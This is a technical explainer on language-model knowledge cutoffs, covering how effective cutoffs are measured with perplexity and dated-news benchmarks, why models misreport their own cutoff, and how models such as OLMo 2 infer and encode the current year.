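# Knowledge Cutoffs and Dates in Language Models: How Models Infer the Date and How Dates Change Their Behavior

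## What a knowledge cutoff is and how one date reaches every copy of a model

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a language model's training data contains little or nothing. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text that has to end somewhere. People then use the model for months or years, and its answers still rest on text from before the cutoff even as laws, prices and office-holders change. The model also has no built-in way to measure how much time has passed. Providers usually supply the date in a line of text at the start of every session. If no one supplies it, the model's output reflects a guess about the date.

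### Training, weights and the missing clock

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a few digits. In the OLMo 2 models, for instance, the year 2002 becomes two tokens, "200" and "2", as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "In 1960 there", most of the probability falls on past-tense verbs such as "was". Put a year well in the future in place of 1960 and the probability moves to "is" or "will". Software around the model picks one token on the basis of these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and so on until the answer is complete. In symbols, the model computes

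$$P_\theta(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and gains most of its knowledge of the world. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples and feedback that make it an assistant, so that it answers a question where a purely pre-trained model might continue with more questions. The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model. Conversations with users do not change the weights.

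Developers could keep training a released model on the news, but they seldom do. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) reports that retraining is far too expensive to keep pace with sources like Wikipedia, which someone edits about every two seconds. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) adds the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data damages knowledge or abilities the model already had. So a model normally keeps the weights it had on release day, and developers add newer knowledge in the next model.

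The formula also shows why a model has no clock, since no term in it represents the time at which the computation runs. The same weights given the same text in September 2026 and September 2027 produce the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between machines. An ordinary program can read the time from the operating system, but a language model receives only tokens, so a date can affect its output only through patterns that training left in the weights or through the text it is given. Some models can run commands on a computer to look up the time, but the result still reaches them as text.

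### The text around the question

The text a user types is usually a small part of what the model receives. It comes after the system prompt, which instructs or informs the model and which the user often cannot see. A chat template, a piece of code shipped with the model, combines the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into the exact text the model receives. The template or the provider's servers may also add the current date, which is called date injection. The developer who wrote the rest of the prompt may not know that the date was added.

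Greedy decoding means always choosing the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same output. An experimenter can then change only the date and attribute any difference in the output to it. Greedy decoding is getting harder to arrange on commercial services. The usual way was to set a randomness parameter called temperature to zero, but according to *Model deprecations*, a page where Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists what it is withdrawing, the October 2026 version of its programming interface no longer accepts that parameter.

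### Reported and effective cutoffs

The reported cutoff is the date that a developer publishes for a model. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists cutoffs of May 18 and June 1, 2026, for the company's two latest models. Training data has no clean boundary between covered and uncovered events, although such exact dates suggest one. People keep writing about an event for years, so a data set that ends in June contains much less about May than one collected two years later would. New collections also contain old text. A 2023 web crawl picks up many pages that nobody has edited since 2019, including some copies of encyclopedia articles that editors have since rewritten.

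A model's effective cutoff for a given source or subject is the date up to which its knowledge proves current when someone tests it. Cheng and colleagues measure how well a model predicts each dated version of a document, and define the effective cutoff as the date of the version it predicts best. A single model can therefore have many effective cutoffs. They give the example of a layperson who asks for tax advice from a model with a reported cutoff of 2023, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022.

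Some developers now acknowledge this unevenness. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists a cutoff of March 2026, with a warning that the model's knowledge stops at January 2025 in some domains. The two dates are fourteen months apart, and the card does not name the domains, so a user cannot tell from it which date applies to a particular question.

Anthropic publishes two dates for each model. The "training data cutoff" is the date the training data ends, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date up to which the company considers the model's knowledge dependable. The two can be months apart, and different pages may give different ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the public help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025, while the comparison table for developers gives February 2025.

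Asking a model for its cutoff can give the wrong date. When Pęzik and colleagues tested xAI's Grok 4 on dated news events, its accuracy did not drop until late 2024, which agrees with the November 2024 cutoff that xAI reports. But when asked for its cutoff, the model answered November 2023.

### From cutoff to release to use

Claude Fable 5.1, for example, is now in service. Its developer page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives June 2026 for both kinds of cutoff and September 1, 2026 for the release. Anthropic has committed not to retire the model, which would make requests to it fail, before September 1, 2027. The model's knowledge was two months old at release and is five months old in early December 2026. It will be fourteen months old when the guaranteed period ends.

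Two months from cutoff to release is short. The developer pages for two older models still in service, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and the corresponding page from Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6, show longer gaps:

| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Release | Earliest retirement | Age of knowledge at release | Age at earliest retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | Feb 5, 2026 | Feb 5, 2027 | 8 months | 20 months |
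| Claude Fable 5 | Jan 2026 | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2027 | 4 months | 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | Sept 1, 2026 | Sept 1, 2027 | 2 months | 14 months |

*Ages count from the end of the cutoff month, to the nearest month.*

The last column is a minimum. Anthropic had promised to keep Claude Haiku 4.5 until at least October 15, 2026, and it was still active at the start of December, 21 months after its reliable cutoff. Models whose weights the developer has published have no end date, since anyone with a copy of the files can keep running them. A newer version also doesn't necessarily have newer knowledge. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same June 2026 cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2 as for its predecessor, 5.1.

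### One set of weights, many sessions

A provider loads the same weights onto many machines and serves millions of sessions from them, rather than training a separate model for each customer. Each running session is a copy of the model. In the formula above, $\theta$ is the same for every copy, and only the tokens differ from one session to the next.

Suppose a government raises its tax-free income threshold from 12,000 to 14,000. It announces the change in November 2026, to take effect on January 1, 2027. The training data of a model with a June 2026 cutoff gives the threshold as 12,000 many times and never as 14,000. When a user asks for the threshold in January 2027, the model answers 12,000. The copy helping an accountant in another city and the copy inside a payroll company's software give the same answer.

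Among a thousand human tax advisers, a few will have missed the announcement, but most will have heard it, and a client who doubts the answer can ask someone else. Asking a second copy of the model provides almost no check, because it has the same weights. Random token sampling helps little. If the old figure has a probability of 0.95, about 95 copies in 100 will give it, and the other five have no source for the correct one. Errors that tend to occur together like this are called correlated errors, and adding more copies does not average them out.

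A user who pastes the announcement into the question will probably get the new figure, and so will one whose session includes a web search that finds it. But either remedy works only for that session, because the weights used in every session still lack the new figure.

Sessions can also share text, such as a line giving the current date. When a provider injects this line, it goes into every conversation and changes in all of them at midnight. If the date is wrong, or the model responds to it unexpectedly, the effect appears everywhere on the same day. Even when it is correct, a line such as "Today is January 10, 2027" doesn't include current tax thresholds. At best, it gives the model reason to warn that its figure may be out of date, and whether the model does so depends on its training.

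### Missing knowledge, presumed date and stated date

A wrong answer about the threshold can arise in more than one way, and the remedies differ.

The model may simply lack the fact. For example, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for intervention. The European Union made that value its limit in February 2024, but the researchers' measurements put the end of the model's knowledge around October 2023. The model answered from older and less protective American standards and gave no sign that they might have been superseded. Telling it the date would not have supplied the missing limit, which could only have come from newer text, either in training or in the prompt.

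A model may also know a fact but apply it at the wrong time. Suppose that, in the tax example, parliament instead passes the law in May 2026, before the cutoff, and the higher threshold still starts in January 2027. The training data then contains both figures, and the right one depends on the current date. If nobody states that date, the model's answer depends on the date it assumes. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that post-trained models, when asked for the current year, name one within a year of the end of their post-training data. That guess is reasonable in the first months after release but gets steadily worse. In 2027, a model that assumes it is still 2026 will give the old threshold even though it has learned the new one.

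Stating a date can also change a model's answers. *ViAdminShift* (2026) is a set of test questions about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged 29 provinces into others. With a plain system prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the pre-reform arrangement in 6% of its answers about 80 local units, so it clearly knew the new arrangement. When the system prompt gave the date as January 1, 2025, before the reform, the share rose to at least 80%. A user would want this change, since the old arrangement was still correct on that date. But a wrong date in the system prompt can also make a model with current knowledge give outdated answers.

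The date in a prompt can also change a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions that they had checked to make sure the answers didn't depend on time. They changed only the date in the system prompt, using every day of 2024. A model's accuracy on a test differed by up to six percentage points between its best and worst dates, and no date was consistently better than the others.

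## Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

The simplest way to find a model's cutoff is to check its developer's documentation. The table below covers models released in September and October 2026, with the older Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Training data cutoff | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Sept 1, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | – | Sept 2026 |
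| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | – | Sept 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | – | Oct 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | – | Sept 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains | – | Sept 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | Aug 2025 | Feb 5, 2026 |

*Where Anthropic publishes two dates, the first column gives the "reliable knowledge" cutoff. A dash means that the developer's model page gives no separate training data date.*

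The release months of the 5.5 models come from Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), and the cutoff of GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI*, a page in the third-party catalogue LLM Reference, dates GPT-6 Astra's introduction to September 3, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* dates its launch on Amazon's cloud service to September 8. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the table uses the model card's date, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as September 2.

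The developers are the only source for all these cutoffs. Anthropic's definition of the reliable cutoff, for instance, sets no threshold for a model's knowledge. The company put Opus 4.6's reliable cutoff three months before the end of the model's training data.

We should expect some gap because people keep writing about any month for years, so the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of all text ever written about a month appears within that month and 5% in each of the next fourteen. A data set that ends in June 2026 then contains 30% of the eventual text about June, 35% of the text about May, and 55% of the text about January. Its coverage is complete only for April 2025 and earlier. A developer can compensate by collecting more recent text or repeating it during training, but readers can't tell from the cutoff date alone whether the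 developer did so.

### Scoring dated versions of the same text

The method in *Dated Data* needs neither a published cutoff nor access to the training data. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, which Cheng and colleagues turn into a standard measure called perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

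Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text that closely resembles the training data tends to have low perplexity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a football club replaces its manager and an encyclopedia article is updated with the new name. In the old version, a model gives four tokens from the sentence naming the manager probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. In the new version, only the last token, the manager's name, is different. The model gives it a probability of 0.01, which raises the perplexity to about 6.3. The lower perplexity on the old version suggests that the model learned from text written before the change.

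One article says little, since most articles don't change in a given month. Averaged over thousands of articles, the figures might look like this:

| Version of the articles | Average perplexity | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| June 2021 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| September 2021 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| December 2021 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
| March 2022 | 11.4 | 0.7 |
| June 2022 | 12.0 | 1.0 |

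*Invented numbers.*

The last column rescales the averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which lets researchers compare the shapes of curves from different models. The minimum falls in September 2021, which is the effective cutoff for these articles. If the developer had reported a cutoff of June 2022, the effective cutoff would be nine months earlier than the reported one.

Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They scored the first 512 tokens of each version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores in each month and averaged the rest. Newspapers rarely rewrite old articles, so for the *New York Times* they compared a different set of 500 articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020.

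The method worked well on models whose cutoff was already known. The Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J model families were trained only on the Pile, a public data set that contains a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2020. Their perplexity on Wikipedia dropped noticeably around that month. On news articles, it began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's web pages end. Smaller models had more jagged perplexity curves, but the minimum stayed in the same place. Samples of 100 articles gave results consistent with the full set.

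The minimum marks the version that the model predicts best, which may not be the latest one it learned from. A model that most closely matches the 2019 version of Wikipedia may still know some facts from 2023. The effective cutoff is therefore closer to the date that a typical answer reflects than to a date after which the model knows nothing.

### Why old versions dominate

RedPajama, an open imitation of an early Llama model, shows how large the gap can be. Its training data included a complete Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, yet its perplexity was lowest on article versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for copies of the articles and matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled. Over 80% of the copies matched versions from before 2023.

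Many of the old versions came in with new web crawls. Developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a 2023 collection from it contains Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016. FalconRW's developers removed every page hosted on Wikipedia, but the model still best matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020, because other sites had copied the articles.

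The other cause of the mismatch is that developers fail to remove all repeated text. C4, a data set built from a single crawl in April 2019, was supposed to keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage. Cheng and colleagues found two documents in it that differed only in spaces and line breaks. Elsewhere they found articles that differed only in their citation numbers, as well as exact duplicates. A program that compares characters can treat near-duplicates as different texts, although a model learns nearly the same thing from each. The training data then contains many older copies alongside the single 2023 snapshot.

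But better removal of duplicates, or deduplication, doesn't always help. The Pile's creators deliberately included the March 2020 snapshot three times. Deduplication deleted these copies of the newest version but left older versions from the web. As a result, a version of Pythia trained on the deduplicated Pile lost its sharp minimum and had an earlier effective cutoff.

These are open models released by early 2024, and most current developers do not publish their training data. The size of RedPajama's lag is therefore weak evidence about a model such as GPT-6 Astra. The same mechanism could still cause a lag wherever a developer combines large web crawls without checking the age of the text. Google DeepMind gives a January 2025 limit for some of Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge, which shows that how recent a model's knowledge is can still differ widely between subjects.

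### Asking about dated events

Perplexity requires token probabilities, so it is of limited use for models available only through a commercial service. The same is true of the method of van Adrichem and colleagues, who look for the year at which a model switches from the past tense to the present or future. LLMLagBench, from November 2025, needs only the model's answers.

Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions from them. They checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. A good question has an answer nobody could have known before the event, such as who was shot dead outside a New York hotel early on December 4, 2024. They rejected questions such as when Cinco de Mayo fell in 2021, which a model can answer without any news.

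Each tested model is told to answer the questions briefly and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. A second model compares each answer with the correct one and gives it a faithfulness score: 0 for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap and 2 for full agreement. On 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.81 and 0.83.

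An algorithm called PELT then looks for dates at which the average score shifts. It divides the time-ordered scores into segments and adds up the squared distances between the scores and their segment's mean. It also adds a fixed penalty for each division, because otherwise it could always improve the fit by dividing the series further. Suppose there are ten scores: 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. With a single mean of 1, the squared distances add up to 8. A division in the middle gives means of 1.8 and 0.2 and reduces the total to 1.6. If the penalty is below 6.4, the algorithm keeps the division and reports its date as a changepoint.

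The results for three models from 2025 show how differently this can turn out:

| Model | Cutoff the model gives | Detected changepoints | Cutoff the developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 | June 2024 |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | Nov 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | Jan 2025 |

The last column corrects the benchmark paper's date for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights. Pęzik and colleagues give OpenAI's declared cutoff as July 2024, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives June 2024. The detected and reported cutoffs are therefore nine months apart. At the changepoint, the model's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19, while the share of questions it declined rose from 6% to only 32%, so it still answered about two-thirds of the questions on later events, mostly wrongly.

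Pęzik and colleagues conclude that the model's reliable knowledge ends in September 2023. That seems right for news, but the model card describes training data focused on science, coding and general knowledge, and the model's score of 0.72 out of 2 before the changepoint shows that it was weak on news in general. Its knowledge of other subjects, such as programming tools, might extend later, and a benchmark built from newspapers can't detect that.

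Grok 4 had one clear drop, in late 2024. It averaged about 1.7 before that, and the share of questions it declined then rose from 6.5% to 77%. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its pre-training may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic later added a more limited set of newer text.

Refusal rates give reason to doubt that explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions in the first period and 47% in the second. If every refusal scored 0, the answers it gave averaged 1.75 in both periods, and the rise in refusals accounts for the entire February 2023 drop. The model may have known fewer of the answers, or post-training may have made it more cautious about recent events. The scores can't distinguish between these two causes.

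The date is also suspiciously common. Eleven of the benchmark's 35 models, from nine developers, have their first changepoint on February 19 or 26, 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have finished a phase of training within the same week. The questions may become harder at that point, or the developers may share a source of web text that has less material from then on. Three other models share gpt-oss-120b's changepoint of September 3, 2023. A late changepoint followed by near-total failure, such as December 2024 for Claude Sonnet 4, is much stronger evidence of a cutoff than an early one followed by a small decline.

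Model size also affects the benchmark's results, though it did not affect the perplexity measurements. Google reports the same August 2024 cutoff for two sizes of its Gemma 3 model, but the benchmark put the larger one's last changepoint at May 2024 and the smaller one's only changepoint at January 2024. The smaller model scored 0.36 even before its changepoint, so its score had little room to fall. The benchmark result may be more relevant to users than the perplexity result, since a fact in the training data is of no use to them if the model cannot produce it.

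### Why the model's own answer is a poor measurement

Pęzik and colleagues also asked each model for its cutoff. Of the 23 models for which they list a developer's date, 17 named an earlier date, six named the same month, and none named a later one.

Training gives a model no record of when its data ended. The model learns from documents written in many different years, and few of them come from the last months before the cutoff. When asked about its cutoff, it therefore relies on whatever its training text contains about dates and language models, and much of that text describes older models. September 2021 was the real cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and web pages from 2023 mention it often. This is probably why gpt-oss-120b gave the same answer almost three years later, though Pęzik and colleagues also consider that OpenAI may have trained the model to be conservative.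 Gemini 2.0 Flash gave both September 2021 and 2023, although its reported cutoff was June 2024.

A correct answer is also weak evidence, because the date may have been in the prompt. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax writes the cutoff of its M3 model into the chat template, and Alibaba puts one in the system prompts of its Qwen models. If a model is repeating such a line, its answer is not evidence about its weights. The survey also reports that Qwen's maintainers warn users not to rely on the dates their models give.

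The stated date also doesn't predict which questions a model will try to answer. Pęzik and colleagues observed that models may give a cutoff that is too early and still invent details about events long after their training data ended. To check whether a model is current on a country's tax rules, for example, it is more informative to turn off web search, ask about several rule changes with known dates, and note where the correct answers stop.

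## How a model infers the current year, and where the year is stored

A model that receives no date still produces text that fits some years better than others. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for the year a model assumes in the grammar of its sentences, such as whether it writes that an election in 2025 "was" or "will be" close, and in its answer when asked what year it is. The two years usually agree in finished assistants, but they come from different stages of training, and most ways of changing one leave the other almost unchanged.

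### Two tests for the assumed year

The associative test uses the prompt "In [year] there" and the probabilities of five possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past tense. "Is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future, because English doesn't separate the two clearly: "In 2025 there is" can continue with "an election scheduled". The associative current year is the first year $y$ in the tested range for which

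$$P_y(\text{was}) + P_y(\text{were}) < P_y(\text{is}) + P_y(\text{are}) + P_y(\text{will})$$

where $P_y$ is the probability of a word after "In $y$ there". Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Year in the prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 2022 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 2023 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 2024 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 2025 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

*Invented numbers.*

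The past tense is the most likely through 2023 but not in 2024, so the associative current year is 2024. The rows don't add up to 1 because other words can follow, but the five words averaged more than 90% of the probability in each of the 13 models in the main experiment.

In the declarative test, van Adrichem and colleagues asked models for the year directly, using greedy decoding and ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" They gave base models, which have had only pre-training, sentences to complete instead, such as "Today, the year is". The declarative current year is the average of the years answered, rounded to a whole number. For example, seven answers of 2023, two of 2022 and one of 2021 average 2022.6, so the declarative current year is 2023.

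The associative result doesn't depend much on the exact wording. Six other templates, including "In the magic show in [year], there magically", produced the same shift from past to present or future. The researchers also tried twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The meeting was productive in [year]" and the same sentence with "is". The probability of both versions rose as the year approached the end of the training data and dropped sharply at that point.

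Factual knowledge was a much worse guide to the assumed year. The researchers asked two sizes of OLMo 2 for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics, phrasing each question three ways. The base models gave the answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff for only 4% of the prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%. After post-training, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and gave the current answer for 25%. Naming an event instead of the year also failed. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the models still favored the past tense, although those games took place in 2026, more than two years after the training data ended.

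### Why verb tense follows the cutoff

In 13 base models, the associative current year differed from the year in which the pre-training data ended by 0.85 years on average. The perplexity method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.71 years. Five of the models show the range of results:

| Model | End of pre-training data | Associative current year | Month with lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Sept 2020 | 2020 | Mar 2020 |
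| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Dec 2023 | 2023 | Oct 2018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Dec 2023 | 2024 | Sept 2018 |

Adding a month to the prompt ("In 2023 May there") reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years. More than half of the remaining error came from OLMo 2 7B, whose switch moved to January 2029.

The comparison is a little unfair because perplexity measures the date of the text a model predicts best, which makes it the better method for finding out how current the model's encyclopedia knowledge is. Verb tense is better for estimating when the training data ended.

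The average error of 0.85 years also looks better than it is. Five of the 13 models have data that ends in 2020 and the other eight have data that ends in 2023, so guessing 2023 every time would give an average error of only 1.15 years. The complete separation between the two groups is more convincing. All five older models switch tense at 2019 or 2020, and all eight newer ones switch between 2021 and 2024.

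This is probably because people keep writing about a year after it ends. By the end of 2023, people had been writing about 2015 in the past tense for eight years, while much of the text about 2023 was written during or before that year. A model trained on this text should switch tense near the end of its data, and perhaps a little before. Eight of the 13 models switched early, and only one switched late.

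OLMo 2 allows a direct check because its developer publishes the training data. The model was pre-trained first on a large collection of web text, then on a smaller, higher-quality mix. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted verbs in a sample from each stage. Their strict count included only verbs right after the exact words "In [year] there", and their looser count included any sentence containing both "in [year]" and one of the five verbs. They then applied the definition of the associative current year to the counts.

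| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Strict count | 2020 | 2024 |
| Looser count | 2017 | 2023 |

When the data changed, the models' associative year shifted with the counts. It stayed roughly constant within a training stage, and post-training hardly affected it. A developer can apparently shift the associative year by choosing different text for the end of pre-training.

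### How post-training sets the stated year

The declarative current year developed differently. After pre-training, OLMo 2 1B had a declarative year of 2011, 12 years before its 2023 cutoff. Its answers were also inconsistent, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts, and the years it gave had an average probability of only 6%.

That changed during supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which the developer trains the model on example conversations. Afterwards every prompt produced 2023, with an average probability of 60%, and later steps changed little.

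Supervised fine-tuning might have this effect because it teaches a model to answer questions, which could be enough for the model to give a year it had already learned in pre-training. Or the model might learn the year from dates in the example conversations. To distinguish between these explanations, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of OLMo 2 1B with altered data.

First they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data and no years. The resulting model answered nine of the ten prompts with a year, always 2021. Its average probability was 19%, compared with 48% for a model that they fine-tuned in the same way on the unaltered data. Learning to answer questions was therefore enough to make the answers consistent, but the model needed the years in the examples to answer 2023.

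Then they kept all the examples and added a constant to every number from 1000 to 9999. A shift of 200, for example, changed 2023 to 2223. They trained eight models this way, with shifts from −35 to +200 years. Each model's declarative year was within one year of the shifted target, and the model with the largest shift gave the current year as 2223.

These results suggest how the two years could differ in a commercial model. If a developer trained a model on web text from 2026 and example conversations from 2023, the model would probably describe 2024 in the past tense but still give 2023 as the current year.

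### Tracing the year inside a model

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it holds an activation, a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer reads the activations and adds to them. In a causal intervention, researchers change an activation while the model is running and see whether the output changes. This can show that a part of the computation affects the output, which observing the activations alone can't.

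Van Adrichem and colleagues ran OLMo 2 7B on pairs of prompts such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2090, there". They copied part of the activation from the second run into the first. If the copied part determines the tense, the model should continue with "is" or "will", even though the prompt still contains 1960.

An algorithm called distributed alignment search learned which part to copy, and the researchers limited it to one direction, which amounts to a single number per token. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 that points in this direction, the new activation is

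$$h' = h_{1960} + (v \cdot h_{2090} - v \cdot h_{1960})\, v$$

The products $v \cdot h$ measure how far each activation extends along the direction. If the value is −3 for 1960 and 4 for 2090, the intervention adds $7v$ and leaves the component perpendicular to $v$ unchanged.

The swap reliably changed the tense when the researchers made it at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22 of 32. The algorithm had more than 20,000 training pairs from which to find a direction that worked, so the researchers also tested whether it could have found one anywhere. A random direction gave the expected tense in 14% of pairs, the share in which both prompts called for the same tense anyway. In a copy of the model with random weights, the algorithm found no direction that worked. Copying from phrases without a year, such as "In summary there", mostly failed too, although it succeeded up to 46% of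 the time in some layers.

The researchers also copied the activation for 1789 from the sum "999 - 1 + 1789 is", where the number is not a year. The swap worked more than 90% of the time in several early layers, but only 35% of the time by layer 22. The early layers apparently treat any suitable four-digit number as a possible year, while later layers are more sensitive to how the text uses it.

The experiment measured only whether the tense changed, so this direction is a signal for whether the year in the prompt belongs with past or future verbs, not a place where the model stores "2023". The assumed current year exists only as the boundary between years that get past verbs and years that get future verbs, and that boundary comes from how the weights turn each year into a tense.

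In a second experiment, the researchers set the output of parts of the model to zero, five layers at a time, and the results agreed with the first. This had the largest effects in early layers at the year's tokens and in later layers at the end of the prompt. Models recall facts about people and places in a similar way, where early layers retrieve an attribute at the name and later layers carry it to where it is used.

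The declarative year showed no such pattern. The researchers asked for either today's date or the current year, each phrased both as a question and as a label to complete, such as "Current year:". They put ten different sets of examples before each of these four phrasings. They again set parts of the model to zero and measured the effect on the probability of the token "202", which begins every year of the 2020s. Results were consistent within each phrasing, but the important tokens and layers differed between phrasings. Often the first token mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. Models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first token whatever it is, so interfering with it can disrupt almost any task.

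That is weaker evidence than the result for verb tense. The researchers did not run the search for a direction on the declarative prompts, and they traced only one model. Their method could have missed a shared pathway. Their finding does fit the fine-tuning results, in which changing the example conversations was enough to move the declarative year by two centuries.

### Attempts to change the year

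If the two years have separate causes, an update may change only one of them. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to update OLMo 2 1B in three ways. They put "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt, fine-tuned on shifted years as described above, and edited the weights. Weight editing makes a small, calculated change to a few layers, meant to alter one association and leave the rest unchanged. One edit targeted the answer to "The current year is", and another targeted the link between years and verb tenses.

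In this table, each cell gives the declarative year first and the associative year second:

| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit of the declarative year | Edit of the associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
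| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The system prompt was tested most thoroughly, with all 351 target years from 1900 to 2250.

A version of the model that had seen such a line during fine-tuning gave the exact declarative year for 94.6% of the 351 target years, with an average error of 0.45 years. A version that had not seen one did so for 50.7%, with an average error of almost seven years. The associative year matched the target for only six target years in the first version (1.7%) and five in the second (1.4%). It always fell between 2019 and 2030, so a few matches would have occurred even if the prompt had had no effect.

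Shifted fine-tuning did somewhat better for the near future. The associative year came close to targets of 2029 and 2041 and moved most of the way to 2058, but it stayed at 2020 for every past target. This difference may arise because pre-training data contains a lot of past-tense text about years like 2005 and very little text of any kind about years like 2045.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also scored the models' probabilities for all years from 1900 to 2250. The score is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the tense that would be right if the target were the current year. Lower is better, and a model that always gave both tenses a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69. The models with targets of 2041 and 2058 did worse than this, scoring 1.24 and 1.52, even though their switch points had moved to roughly the right place.

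Each weight edit mainly changed the year it targeted. Editing the declarative year hit all eight targets exactly and left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. Editing the associative year came within six years of every target, with scores of 0.10 or lower, and left the declarative year at 2022 or 2023. The researchers don't report applying both edits to the same model, so we don't know whether they would work together.

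OLMo 2 1B is a very small model, and a larger one might make better use of the system prompt. The researchers therefore repeated that test on other models, again with 351 target years:

| Model | Declarative year matches | Associative year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
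| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

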